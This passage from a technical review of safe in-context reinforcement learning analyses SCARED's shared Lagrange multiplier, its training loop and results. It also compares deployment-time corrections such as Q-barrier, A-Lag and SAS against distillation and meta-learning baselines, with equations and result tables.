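$$J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k^*\, g_k(\pi) \le p^* .$$

Replacing each $\lambda_k^*$ by the largest of them, and each $g_k$ by its positive part, can only increase the penalty. So $L_\Sigma(\pi, \max_k \lambda_k^*)$ is also at most $p^*$ for every policy. An optimal policy incurs no penalty and reaches $p^*$, so it maximises $L_\Sigma$. If the largest multiplier is positive, at least one episode uses its budget exactly, and the update leaves the shared multiplier unchanged. If all of them are zero, the shared multiplier stays at zero.

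The published statement allows any $\bar\lambda$ at or above the largest $\lambda_k^*$, which is slightly too broad. When an optimal policy's cost is below the budget in every episode, a positive multiplier shrinks at the next update, so it is not part of a fixed point. This does not affect the main result.

A more important gap is that the theorem does not include a full convergence proof, which Moeini and colleagues state is beyond the scope of their work. They sketch a reason to expect the multiplier to settle. It keeps rising while violations persist, and once it exceeds the largest $\lambda_k^*$, the best policy under $L_\Sigma$ has no violations. But this argument requires finding that best policy at every round, whereas neural network training takes small steps based on noisy estimates.

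The theorem also covers only a single task, on which the algorithm can train. SCARED trains one network, with one multiplier, on many tasks and budgets, and the user then deploys the network on a task it has never seen. Because the penalty is exact, a multiplier large enough for the hardest training task should not make the agent overcautious on easier ones. No comparable argument covers the unseen task. Moeini and colleagues rely instead on the hypothesis that a network trained on enough tasks learns a general procedure for exploring within a budget, and only experiments can test that hypothesis.

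### The training loop

The published algorithm builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which an actor network chooses actions and critic networks estimate their consequences. Each round begins with a new task and a starting CTG, drawn between 1 and 15 in DarkRoom and between 10 and 50 in PointGoal and CarGoal. The agent then plays 50 episodes in DarkRoom or 20 in the other environments. Its history carries over between episodes, but its CTG resets to the starting value. The program stores the whole series in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, and trains on batches of 32 series.

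The reward critic $Q$ and the cost critic $Q^c$ learn to predict future reward and future cost. Their targets at each step are

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q'(s_{t+1}, a'_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q^{c\prime}(s_{t+1}, a'_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount just below 1, $Q'$ and $Q^{c\prime}$ are slowly updated copies of the critics, and $a'_{t+1}$ is the action that a similar copy of the actor would take next. The actor proposes an action $\hat a_t$ and minimises

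$$L_p = -\,Q(s_t, \hat a_t) + \lambda\, v_e\, Q^c(s_t, \hat a_t).$$

The mask $v_e$ is 1 if the total cost of the episode exceeded the budget and 0 otherwise. If two stored episodes cost 4 and 12 on a budget of 8, the program trains the actor only for reward at every step of the first and also penalizes predicted cost at every step of the second. The mask implements the positive part $[g_k]_+$, which has the same slope as the cost when an episode is over budget and zero slope when it is under. The amount by which an episode exceeds the budget does not change the mask and affects training only through $\lambda$.

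In May 2026 Kwon and colleagues described SCARED's implementation in more detail, since their own method builds on it. Estimates of future reward include later episodes, while estimates of future cost stop at the end of the current one, which fits a budget that resets each episode. An action in the first episode that reveals the goal can therefore get credit for the reward collected in the tenth, which makes exploration worth learning. With the discount of 0.999 used at deployment, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 37% of its value. A collision that helps the agent avoid collisions in later episodes gets no credit for this in the cost estimate.

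The implementation has four critics for reward and four for cost. To be cautious, it trains the actor using the lowest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate. A small imitation term also trains the actor to repeat stored actions that led to more reward than average. This term does not account for cost, so it can reinforce a high-reward action from an episode that went over budget.

Another feature, which doesn't appear in the published algorithm, changes the mask to −1 when an episode leaves more than a set fraction of its budget unused. This turns the penalty into a bonus for predicted cost. The bonus presumably encourages bolder exploration when much of the budget remains, but it also treats the budget partly as a target, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The fraction determines how often the bonus applies, and at a fraction of 1 it never does.

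### Expected and sampled costs

The theorem is about expected costs, but the training program has only the costs of single episodes. The mask depends on whether an episode went over budget, and the multiplier is meant to follow the worst episode in a sampled series.

This can make a large difference. In the example with two routes, the even mixture satisfies the theorem because its expected cost is exactly 5, although half of its episodes cost 8. A sampled series of 50 episodes would almost certainly include one that cost 8, so the multiplier would keep rising. It would settle only when the highest cost among the 50 episodes averaged 5. If the episodes are independent, that happens when the agent takes the risky route about once in 73 episodes. Its average return would then be 6.06 and its average cost 2.08, compared with 8 and 5 for the even mixture.

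The training rule is thus closer to a strict limit than the theorem is, but it reduces return. Moeini and colleagues conclude that SCARED's fixed points satisfy "strict safety constraints", but their proof covers only the expected cost. Any extra strictness comes from the sampling and is unproven.

The pseudocode also probably contains a mistake. The text and the proof both base the multiplier on the worst episode in the series, but the pseudocode resets the running maximum at the start of each episode, so the multiplier would depend on the last episode instead. The agent usually has the most information in the last episode, so a multiplier based on it could fail to reflect high costs in the early episodes.

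The practical argument for a single multiplier is based on one comparison in DarkRoom. During training, Moeini and colleagues tracked the total return of SCARED and the version with separate multipliers on 10 test rooms, and their predicted value on 250 training rooms. They found SCARED more stable and easier to tune. These measurements support the claim that SCARED trains more stably, but they don't include cost, so they don't show which version is safer.

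### How SCARED responds to its budget

Moeini and colleagues tested whether the budget changes the agent's behaviour by running the frozen network on the test tasks at 100 budgets in each environment.

SCARED's total return rose with its budget in all five environments. Its maximum episode cost also rose, staying close to the budget and nearly always below it. None of the other methods, including the original Safe AD, showed this pattern.

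This is the best evidence so far that an in-context agent can learn to use a budget as intended, by taking more risk when the budget is larger. However, the maximum costs are averages over test tasks. The test layouts in DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal were new, but every budget tested fell within the training range, so the results provide little evidence of how SCARED would handle a budget far outside that range.

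In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues used SCARED as the baseline for their own method, and their results also show how little of the budget SCARED uses in a typical episode.

| Environment | Average test budget | SCARED's mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 8 | 1.66 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 4.0 (from the third episode) |
| CarGoal | 30 | 2.95 (from the second episode) |
| HalfCheetah | 2.5 | 1.84 |
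| Ant | 2.5 | 1.34 |

An agent can have a low mean and a maximum near the budget if it uses most of its budget in one early episode and then avoids the hazards it found, which would be sensible behaviour. But in DarkRoom, SCARED also seems too cautious. At a budget near 1, its total return over 50 episodes was less than 10, so it usually failed to reach the goal. Kwon and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fully convert its budget into return. Sampling makes the training rule stricter, which would make the agent more cautious, though nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

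### Online pretraining compared with distillation

SCARED outperformed the original Safe AD in all five environments, and Moeini and colleagues report that it also needed less training in DarkRoom.

| DarkRoom pretraining | SCARED | Original Safe AD |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | about 1 million | about 4 million |
| Network parameters | about 6 million | about 25 million |

Safe AD's step count includes the PPO-Lagrangian runs that produced its histories, so the comparison covers the whole process for both methods. The smaller network doesn't seem to have been a lucky choice, since SCARED's results hardly changed when Moeini and colleagues halved or doubled its embedding width, whereas Safe AD's depended strongly on its number of layers.

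The figure of 1 million steps is hard to reconcile with the later paper, in which Kwon and colleagues state that they kept SCARED's original pretraining budget of 3,000 epochs in DarkRoom, each with 1,500 steps in every training environment. That comes to 4.5 million steps even with only one environment running at a time. Either the two papers count steps differently or the training got longer, in which case SCARED no longer has an advantage in data.

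The two methods also used very different numbers of training tasks. A DarkRoom series lasts at most 1,500 steps, so even 1 million steps include at least 667 series, each in a newly drawn room, compared with 8 training tasks for the original Safe AD. An agent that has practised on hundreds of layouts should cope better with a new one, whatever its training objective. Part of SCARED's lead may therefore come from the variety of its tasks. Online pretraining provides this variety with almost no extra work, but a designer could also give it to a distilled agent.

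The newer Safe AD trained on far more tasks, but in November 2026 Kwon and colleagues didn't compare it with SCARED. Their reason was that SCARED learns by interacting with the training environments under its own objective, while they were studying how much better data and a correction at deployment could improve distillation. The published numbers allow only a rough comparison. In CarGoal, SCARED reached the goal in about 90% of attempts by its seventh episode, and its mean cost was 2.95 from the second episode on. Over the last three of 20 episodes, the newer Safe AD reached the goal 49% of the time at a mean cost of 14.77, even though its test layouts differed less from its training layouts than SCARED's did.

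Results on the running tasks are less clear. In HalfCheetah, SCARED's mean return was 253 and the newer Safe AD's was 243. In Ant, SCARED averaged 248, while Safe AD averaged 351 over its final episodes. Safe AD incurred higher costs in both tasks, but it also had larger budgets, up to 15 instead of 5. Online pretraining therefore clearly does better when the agent has to search a map, which is where learning to explore matters most. A good scripted teacher may do about as well when the only hidden fact is a speed limit.

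### Methods that update their weights at test time

Moeini and colleagues also compared SCARED with two methods from safe meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Both methods update the agent's weights on the new task, so neither learns in context.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains starting weights so that a few gradient steps lead to a good policy. The version in these tests subtracts a cost penalty with a fixed weight of 1. SafeMeta (Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses a formula to calculate a safe policy update for the new task and is guaranteed to keep the policy safe throughout adaptation. Both methods were trained for 15,000 rounds with 20 tasks per round and made $K$ gradient updates on each test task.

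MAML with a penalty did not combine safe behaviour with good returns in any environment. SafeMeta earned higher returns in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations, and neither method's behaviour changed with the budget. In the May 2026 tests, SafeMeta's average cost in HalfCheetah was about 6 with a budget of 1, so the conditions for its guarantee presumably don't hold in these tasks. Kwon and colleagues' November paper also includes both methods, with results from a preliminary study that used a different protocol. SafeMeta's return in the running tasks stayed near 210 at a cost of about 2.5, while MAML's was negative at a cost below 1. Neither improved much over the episodes.

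Moeini and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a history that carries over between episodes. This is plausible, especially in DarkRoom, where every episode returns zero until the agent finds the goal. Until then, the reward provides no signal for gradient updates. After one success, a gradient step may change the policy only slightly, whereas SCARED's input now contains the goal's position, so its next action can depend on it directly.

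The comparison is less informative about budgets. With a fixed penalty weight, the budget is a constant in MAML's objective and has no effect on the gradient. Unless the policy also receives the budget as an input, it cannot respond to changes in the budget, so its flat response across budgets follows from the design.

The networks may also have differed greatly in size. Moeini and colleagues describe the baselines' 205,510 parameters as comparable to SCARED's, but elsewhere in the paper they give SCARED about 6 million in DarkRoom, 29 times as many. A fairer test of whether weight updates help would start with a network that takes its history as input, as SCARED does, and also update its weights.

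### The cost of learning online

Like PPO-Lagrangian, SCARED learns to stay within its cost budget by exceeding it during training. Its multiplier starts at zero, so collisions initially carry no penalty. In the 9 × 9 DarkRoom, obstacles fill 25 of 81 cells. An agent that visited every cell equally often over 100,000 steps would hit an obstacle roughly 30,000 times, and the real number could be higher because the training obstacles cluster around the starting point.

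In a simulator, these collisions use only computing time. On a physical robot, they would make the method impractical. Pretraining on slightly safer tasks would not solve the problem, because the training needs violations to set the multiplier and train the cost critic. SCARED is therefore practical only with a simulator similar enough to the real task for the learned caution to carry over.

Distillation trains the network on stored data, but producing that data can incur the same costs. For the original Safe AD, PPO-Lagrangian incurred them. For the newer version, Kwon and colleagues collected nearly 15 million steps of histories for each DarkRoom model from a teacher that sometimes exceeded the budget. They had also trained the robots' controllers without accounting for the environment's cost. Distillation has an advantage if suitable histories already exist, or if a person or a cautious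 program can collect them safely. Otherwise, the harm occurs earlier, while the data is being produced.

A simulator also limits which hazards the penalty can cover, because the agent gets no practice at avoiding those the simulator leaves out. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that SCARED doesn't remove the risk from hazards missing from the model, and that it needs a cost signal and a well-chosen budget, which may take expert knowledge to set. The agent could still learn about a missing hazard from its context after deployment, but only if a sensor on the real machine registers the harm as a cost.

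## Correcting the agent's actions at deployment

A network can receive its remaining budget at every step and still favour an action that will probably exceed it. In SCARED and Safe AD, the budget is one input among many, and pretraining alone determines how it affects the action probabilities. Neither network compares the budget with an estimate of each action's cost. On an unfamiliar layout, either network may give high probability to a move with a likely cost of 8 when only 5 of the budget is left. Exceeding the budget in one episode doesn't force a correction in the next. The excess cost appears in the context, but the network responds to it only as it learned to during pretraining.

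Kwon and colleagues have proposed two corrections that adjust the network's output action probabilities without changing its weights. Q-barrier, from May 2026, compares each action's predicted future cost with the remaining budget. A-Lag, from a later paper, penalises predicted immediate cost with a Lagrange multiplier that rises after an episode goes over budget. A third method, SAS, from a different group, changes the context instead of the probabilities.

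### Comparing predicted cost with what is left

Q-barrier builds on SCARED. An encoder turns the context and the current state into a vector called the latent state. Four cost critics use this vector to estimate how much cost the agent will incur over the rest of the episode if it takes a given action. Because the vector depends on the context, the estimates can change as the context grows. In the room with an obstacle at (7, 5), the estimate for stepping right from (6, 5) can at first reflect only how common obstacles are. After a collision there, it should rise to at least 1.

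The method uses the highest of the four estimates, written $\hat Q_C^+$. If the critics estimate 5.5, 6, 7 and 8, it treats the action as costing 8. This makes it less likely that a single low estimate lets a dangerous action through. The margin of an action $A$ in latent state $Z_t$ is the remaining budget minus this estimate:

$$b_Q(A) = B_t - \hat Q_C^+(Z_t, A).$$

A negative margin means that the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. The standard version of Q-barrier, the soft shield, reduces an action's probability exponentially with the size of the predicted excess:

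$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(A) = \frac{\pi_\theta(A)\,\exp\!\big(-[-b_Q(A)]_+\big)}{\sum_{A'} \pi_\theta(A')\,\exp\!\big(-[-b_Q(A')]_+\big)} .$$

Suppose that 5 of the budget is left and the network is choosing between three actions.

| Predicted cost | Base probability | Weight after the penalty | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.5 | $0.5\,e^{-3} \approx 0.025$ | 0.05 |

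The probability of the network's most likely action drops from 50% to 5%. The other two keep their ratio of 2 to 3, because the rule doesn't favour the lower-cost action when both pass the budget check. If the budget were already used up, all three would fail the check, and their probabilities would become about 82%, 17% and 1%. The agent would still have to act, but it would usually take the action with the lowest predicted cost.

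In DarkRoom, the shield can evaluate every possible action. A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the shield instead samples eight candidates from the policy and reweights those. It leaves out the factor $\pi_\theta(A)$ because more probable actions already appear more often among the samples. The shield can't choose an action that wasn't sampled, so if all eight candidates are bad, it will still choose a bad one.

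Kwon and colleagues deployed a more lenient rule than this formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in DarkRoom and the running tasks, and by 1.5 in PointGoal and CarGoal, before the comparison. In the example above, the threshold rises from 5 to 6.25 or 7.5, and the action with a predicted cost of 8 keeps a probability of about 0.15 or 0.38 instead of 0.05. These probabilities are based on costs and critic estimates being in the same units. The implementation also rescales costs, which changes how strongly the exponential penalizes costs above the threshold. The extra allowance presumably offsets the pessimism of taking the highest estimate. The allowance shrinks with the budget, so it permits the most extra risk early in an episode.

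### What the margin bound does and doesn't cover

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the margin can shrink. Let $b_V$ be the margin of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. If it is zero or more, the critics predict that at least one way of continuing fits the budget. After any chosen action $A_t$, the next step's margin satisfies

$$b_{V,t+1} \;\ge\; b_{Q,t}(A_t) - \Delta_t - L_Q\,\varepsilon .$$

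The term $\Delta_t$ is the critic's shortfall, meaning how far its estimate for $A_t$ fell below the cost the agent then incurred plus the lowest predicted cost of continuing. The last term covers errors in a learned model that predicts the next latent state. The model's error is at most $\varepsilon$, which can change a cost estimate by at most $L_Q\,\varepsilon$.

Suppose the agent has 5 left in its budget and picks an action with a predicted cost of 3, so its margin is 2. The action costs 1, and the cheapest continuation from the new state has a predicted cost of 4. The original estimate should have been at least 5, so it was 2 too low. The agent now has 4 left and a predicted cost of 4, so the margin has fallen from 2 to 0, the largest drop the bound allows. If the critic had predicted a continuation cost of 2, the margin would still be 2.

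The same errors add up over an episode. Summing the one-step bound gives

$$G_c(\tau) - \delta \;\le\; -\,b_{V,0} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_t + \Delta_t + L_Q\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\Delta^{\text{sel}}_t$ is the difference in predicted cost between the chosen action and the cheapest candidate. Nothing in the method keeps this sum small. If the terms average 0.05 per step and the initial margin is zero, the bound allows an overrun of 10 in a 200-step episode, which is twice the largest budget in these running tasks. The soft shield can also choose an action with a negative margin at any step. And the theorem concerns the real remaining budget, whereas the deployed rule uses the enlarged one. The bound shows which errors would lead to overspending, but a user can't calculate a safety guarantee from it before deployment.

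### Average gains over SCARED

Kwon and colleagues tested Q-barrier and SCARED at 100 budgets in each environment. The table shows how Q-barrier's total return and mean episode cost differed from SCARED's, averaged over those budgets.

| Environment | Total return | Mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| PointGoal | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| CarGoal | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |
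| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |

Q-barrier improved substantially on both measures in DarkRoom and Ant. In DarkRoom, the difference was especially large at small budgets. With a budget near 1, Q-barrier's total return over 50 episodes was above 40, more than four times SCARED's. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the average cost hardly changed, because Q-barrier's higher costs in the opening episodes offset its lower costs later. Q-barrier's mean cost stayed within all but the near-zero budgets in the sweep.

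The HalfCheetah result is harder to count as a success. Mean return fell from 253 to 154 and mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35, with an average budget of 2.5. SCARED was already below that average, so Q-barrier lost two-fifths of the return for a cost reduction that the average budget did not require. Kwon and colleagues accurately call this a more conservative trade-off, but a user who had set a budget of 2.5 would probably prefer SCARED's higher return.

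Q-barrier differs from SCARED in its training as well as its filter against costly actions, which partly explains how it could raise return. Kwon and colleagues trained it separately and added losses that make the encoder predict the next latent state, the reward and the cost. An ablation in DarkRoom separates some of the effects of these differences.

| Model | Mean return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
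| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.66 |
| Prediction losses, no barrier | 0.808 | 2.00 |
| Barrier, no prediction losses | 0.770 | 1.75 |
| Both, one critic | 0.770 | 1.24 |
| Both, two critics | 0.836 | 1.36 |
| Both, four critics (full Q-barrier) | 0.898 | 0.92 |

The prediction losses alone account for two-thirds of the gain in return, but they increase cost. The barrier alone also raises return but doesn't lower cost below SCARED's, possibly because the shield is active while the DarkRoom agent collects its training experience, so the policy develops differently. Only the combination reduces cost, which suggests that the budget check needs a representation good enough to predict cost from. Using more critics raises return but doesn't steadily lower cost.

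Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget also seems to matter. In another DarkRoom test, Kwon and colleagues replaced the barrier with a flat penalty on predicted cost, which applies regardless of the remaining budget. With a remaining budget of 15, the barrier would not affect the three actions in the earlier example, while the flat penalty would still push the agent strongly towards the one with the lowest predicted cost. Without the prediction losses, the agent with the barrier had a return of 0.769 at a cost of 1.75, compared with 0.633 and 1.83 for the agent with the flat penalty. When they made the penalties ten times as strong, without retraining, both agents nearly stopped reaching the goal, and their returns fell to 0.218 with the barrier and 0.128 with the flat penalty.

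### How accurate the critics are

Kwon and colleagues measured several kinds of error on test tasks to see how closely the trained critics met the conditions that the bound assumes. The upper-bound check below tests whether a critic's estimate was at least as high as the cost incurred at that step plus the discounted cost of the lowest-cost continuation. The last two columns cover decisions made before the agent had exceeded its budget, and use the enlarged threshold.

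| Environment | Latent prediction error | Upper-bound check holds | Chosen action fails the budget check | No candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.0025 | 72.2% | 0.9% | not reported |
| PointGoal | 0.0077 | 89.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CarGoal | 0.0091 | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0460 | 70.5% | 22.5% | 20.7% |
| Ant | 0.0048 | 89.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

According to this check, the critics underestimate cost in roughly 10 to 30% of steps. Using the highest of the four estimates instead of their average makes the check fail less often in DarkRoom, CarGoal and Ant but slightly more often in PointGoal and HalfCheetah. Using the highest raises the estimate for the current action, which makes the check easier to pass, but it also raises the estimate for the continuation, which makes the check harder to pass.

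The model that predicts the next latent state is not used to choose actions at deployment, and its errors barely affect the cost estimates. Replacing the real next state with the predicted one changed HalfCheetah's estimated cost by 0.043, the smallest change of the five environments, although the critics' units may differ across them. This weakens Kwon and colleagues' suggestion that HalfCheetah's large prediction error makes its barrier too conservative.

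In about a fifth of HalfCheetah decisions, all eight sampled actions had a predicted cost above the enlarged budget, and sampling 16 didn't help. Some of these cases must come from budgets close to zero. But the actual cost per episode averaged only 0.35, so the critics were probably overestimating future cost as well. When all the sampled actions exceed the budget, the soft rule favours the one with the lowest predicted cost, which for a running robot generally means slowing down.

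The last two columns also help explain why a hard version of the shield behaves much like the soft one. Hard filtering removes every action that fails the check, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. In the running tasks, the soft shield picks a failing action only slightly more often than all the candidates fail, so it seldom picks one when a passing action is available. In DarkRoom, hard filtering slightly lowered both cost and return. In HalfCheetah, it raised both, although a stricter rule should be safer when the critics are accurate. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to small errors that move an action across the threshold, which affect a hard rule abruptly but a soft one gradually.

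The number of candidates made little difference in PointGoal and CarGoal, but in HalfCheetah, more candidates raised both return and cost. Kwon and colleagues used eight candidates in every environment rather than tuning the number for each.

### A penalty that learns between episodes

A-Lag uses the same transformer, inputs and imitation loss as the newer Safe AD. It adds a cost head, a single linear layer that reads the network's internal vector $u$ at the current state and predicts the immediate cost of each action. During training, the head learns by regression from the costs in the teacher's histories:

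$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\hat c(u_t, A_t) - C_{t+1}/c_0\big)^2\Big].$$

Dividing by $c_0$, the standard deviation of the immediate cost in the training data, puts costs on a common scale. The training program blocks this loss from changing the rest of the network, so the policy still learns only by imitation. At deployment, the reweighted policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(A \mid u) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(A \mid u)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\hat c(u, A)\big).$$

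At $\lambda = 0$, $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy the network learned. As $\lambda$ grows, actions with high predicted cost become less likely. Among all policies, $\pi_\lambda$ minimises the sum of its divergence from the learned policy and $\lambda$ times its expected predicted cost.

Continuous actions need no sampled candidates. The policy is a Gaussian, and the cost head outputs a quadratic function of the action, with slope $g$ and curvature $\kappa \ge 0$ in each dimension. The reweighted policy is then another Gaussian, with mean

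$$\mu_\lambda = \frac{\mu/v - \lambda g}{1/v + \lambda\kappa},$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the original mean and variance. For a motor command with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, a slope of 1 and no curvature, a multiplier of 1 lowers the mean to 0.75.

The multiplier starts at zero in every deployment and changes after each episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Big[\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}}\Big]_{0}^{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

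The brackets keep the multiplier between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. $B_0$ is the deployment's budget, $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the environment's range, and $\eta$ is the step size. In DarkRoom, $B_{\max}$ is 15 and both $\eta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are 1. If the budget is 5 and the first episode has a cost of 11, the multiplier rises from 0 to $6/15 = 0.4$. If the next episode has a cost of 3, the multiplier drops by $2/15$ to about 0.27.

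How much this changes the agent's behaviour depends on $c_0$. If one step in ten costs 1, then $c_0$ is 0.3, and a move that is certain to cause a collision has a scaled cost of 3.3. A multiplier of 0.4 reduces the weight of that move to 26% of its original value, and a multiplier of 0.27 reduces it to about 41%. At either multiplier, an agent that strongly favours the move would often still make it. At $\lambda_{\max}$, the move's weight would be under 4% of its original value.

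While the multiplier is between its limits, it is proportional to the total cost over budget so far. In the example, the two episodes together are 4 over budget, so the multiplier is $4/15$, or about 0.27. An agent that far exceeds the budget once can therefore bring the penalty back down with a run of episodes under budget, much as the average limit allows. The floor at zero at least prevents the agent from building up credit before it exceeds the budget.

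Kwon and colleagues chose $\lambda_{\max}$ separately for each environment by testing fixed multipliers on training tasks. They took the largest tested value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of its level without a penalty. This gave 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. They set the step size equal to $\lambda_{\max}$ in every environment, a choice they made once, in DarkRoom. The 75% rule limits how much the penalty can reduce return but doesn't test whether the maximum penalty keeps cost within budget.

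### What a larger multiplier guarantees

For a fixed context, a larger multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. Kwon and colleagues prove this by showing that

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[\hat c(u, A)\big] = -\operatorname{Var}_{A\sim\pi_\lambda}\big(\hat c(u, A)\big) \le 0 .$$

As $\lambda$ increases, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across actions. Suppose two actions are equally likely and have scaled predicted costs of 0 and 2. The expected cost is 1 at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the costly action has a probability of 0.31 and the expected cost is 0.62. If both actions had a predicted cost of 2, the variance would be zero and the multiplier would have no effect. A robot already inside a wide hazard may be in this position, since it will incur a cost at the next step whatever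 it does.

Requiring the context to stay fixed is a strong condition, because a different action leads to a different state and a different record, after which the comparison no longer holds. In DarkRoom, avoiding a known obstacle may send the agent across several cells it has never visited, with a higher total cost. The cost head predicts only one step ahead, so it can't account for this. Kwon and colleagues state that the result doesn't show that actual episode costs fall as the multiplier rises, or that the agent will meet its budget.

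On the training tasks, larger fixed multipliers lowered the violation rate in DarkRoom, HalfCheetah and Ant. In PointGoal and CarGoal, it sometimes rose with the multiplier. A robot with momentum has limited control over its next-step cost, so one-step predictions may be least useful in these two environments, though nobody has tested this.

### A-Lag's costs and returns

The table compares Safe AD with A-Lag, and with A-Lag when its multiplier stays at zero. Return is the average over the last three episodes, and cost is the average over all episodes.

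| Environment | Safe AD return | A-Lag return, $\lambda = 0$ | A-Lag return | Safe AD cost | A-Lag cost, $\lambda = 0$ | A-Lag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 220.9 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 |
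| Ant | 350.9 | 289.0 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 |

A-Lag has a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. As with the violation rates, part of the gap remains when A-Lag's multiplier is set to zero, and that part probably comes from chance in training. Comparing A-Lag with and without the multiplier isolates the effect of the correction.

By that measure, CarGoal is the clearest success. The multiplier lowered cost by 17%, with reductions in all three training runs, while the success rate fell from about 51% to 46%. In DarkRoom, the multiplier also lowered cost in every run, but only by 5%, and A-Lag had about half of its total advantage over Safe AD without the multiplier. The reduction in HalfCheetah was also consistent, at 8%. In PointGoal, the effect was small, and cost rose in one of the three runs.

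In Ant, the multiplier raised mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08, mostly because of one training run in which cost rose by 1.45. In the other two runs, it changed by −0.06 and +0.22. One possible cause is that the cost head learned only from actions the teacher took. A large multiplier may favour actions unlike those, for which the predictions are unreliable. A-Lag still had a lower cost than Safe AD, but only because its network's cost was already lower before any correction.

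The adaptive multiplier also had a lower mean cost than a fixed one in four environments, with Ant again the exception. This is limited evidence for learning between episodes. In PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, the adaptive multiplier rose well above the fixed value on training tasks, so its lower cost may reflect a larger penalty. In DarkRoom, where the two multipliers were similar in size, the adaptive one had a cost of 3.45 and a return of 0.832, compared with 3.47 and 0.831 for the fixed one. Kwon and colleagues didn't test a fixed multiplier equal to the adaptive one's average, which would have separated the two explanations.

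A-Lag's overall advantage also depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues retrained both methods on five mixtures of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of the 25 combinations of mixture and environment. If each comparison were a coin toss, A-Lag would have the lower cost in 16 or more about one time in nine. With only strong teachers, A-Lag's cost was lower in all five environments, but so was its return. With only weak teachers, its mean cost in Ant was 18.95, against 6.15 for Safe AD. The correction itself seems useful in CarGoal and slightly useful in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah, but these results do not strongly support the claim that A-Lag generally has a lower cost than Safe AD.

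### Imagined trajectories as prompts

SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety) puts an example of safe behaviour into the context instead of adjusting the action probabilities. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) presented it for networks trained on logged data, such as the Decision Transformer and its constrained version, CDT. SAS adds a component that predicts the next state, so the network can generate imaginary trajectories without acting.

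SAS judges these trajectories by how familiar they are. Each state and action has an energy,

$$E(s,a) = -\log \hat\rho(s,a),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of how often the network's policy visits that pair. Common situations have low energy and rare ones high energy. The method then looks for behaviour that resembles a Lyapunov function, a quantity from control theory that never increases as a system settles, like the energy of a ball coming to rest in a bowl.

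The network simulates five trajectories from the starting state, and the program keeps the one with the lowest peak energy. It takes the five state–action pairs that lead up to that peak and uses them as a temporary prompt. The network then simulates five more trajectories with this prompt in its context. The program selects the one with the most steps that satisfy the Lyapunov condition, takes five pairs from it, and puts those in the context for the real episode.

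This procedure does not use costs. It works only to the extent that familiar behaviour is safe, which is plausible when the logs come mostly from experts who avoided hazards. On 12 robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, SAS lowered CDT's average cost from 1.18 to 0.895 times the limit, with almost the same reward. With SAS, CDT's average cost was within the limit on nine of those tasks, up from three. On eight tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, SAS lowered the average cost from 1.04 to 0.37 times the limit but halved the reward, from 0.68 to 0.34.

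The selection step contributes less than these results suggest. The poster for Han and colleagues' paper gives averages for a plain Decision Transformer on the 12 Safety Gymnasium tasks. SAS lowered the average cost from 1.24 to 1.03, but a randomly chosen imagined trajectory lowered it to 1.13, over half the reduction SAS achieved. Even a prompt chosen for its high energy lowered it to 1.17. With SAS, 87% of episodes still incurred some cost, compared with 89% without it.

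The method also has a probabilistic bound, under which the selected trajectory becomes less likely to leave the familiar region as the method imagines more trajectories. The bound does not cover cost, and its proof treats the steps of a trajectory as independent. In practice, imagining 100 trajectories instead of five made little difference, though it raised cost in one task. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method's safety depends on how well the data cover the task, and that imagining trajectories adds computation.

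SAS would face a harder problem in safe in-context reinforcement learning than in the standard Safety Gymnasium tasks, where the robot can sense nearby hazards. A DarkRoom agent cannot sense them, so before its first collision it cannot distinguish an imagined trajectory through an obstacle from one through a clear cell. The test layouts also place goals in regions that were rare in training, so a preference for familiar states could keep the agent away from the goal. Nobody has tested SAS on these tasks.

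### How the three corrections differ

| | Q-barrier | A-Lag | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Cost over the rest of the episode | Cost of the next step | How familiar an imagined trajectory is |
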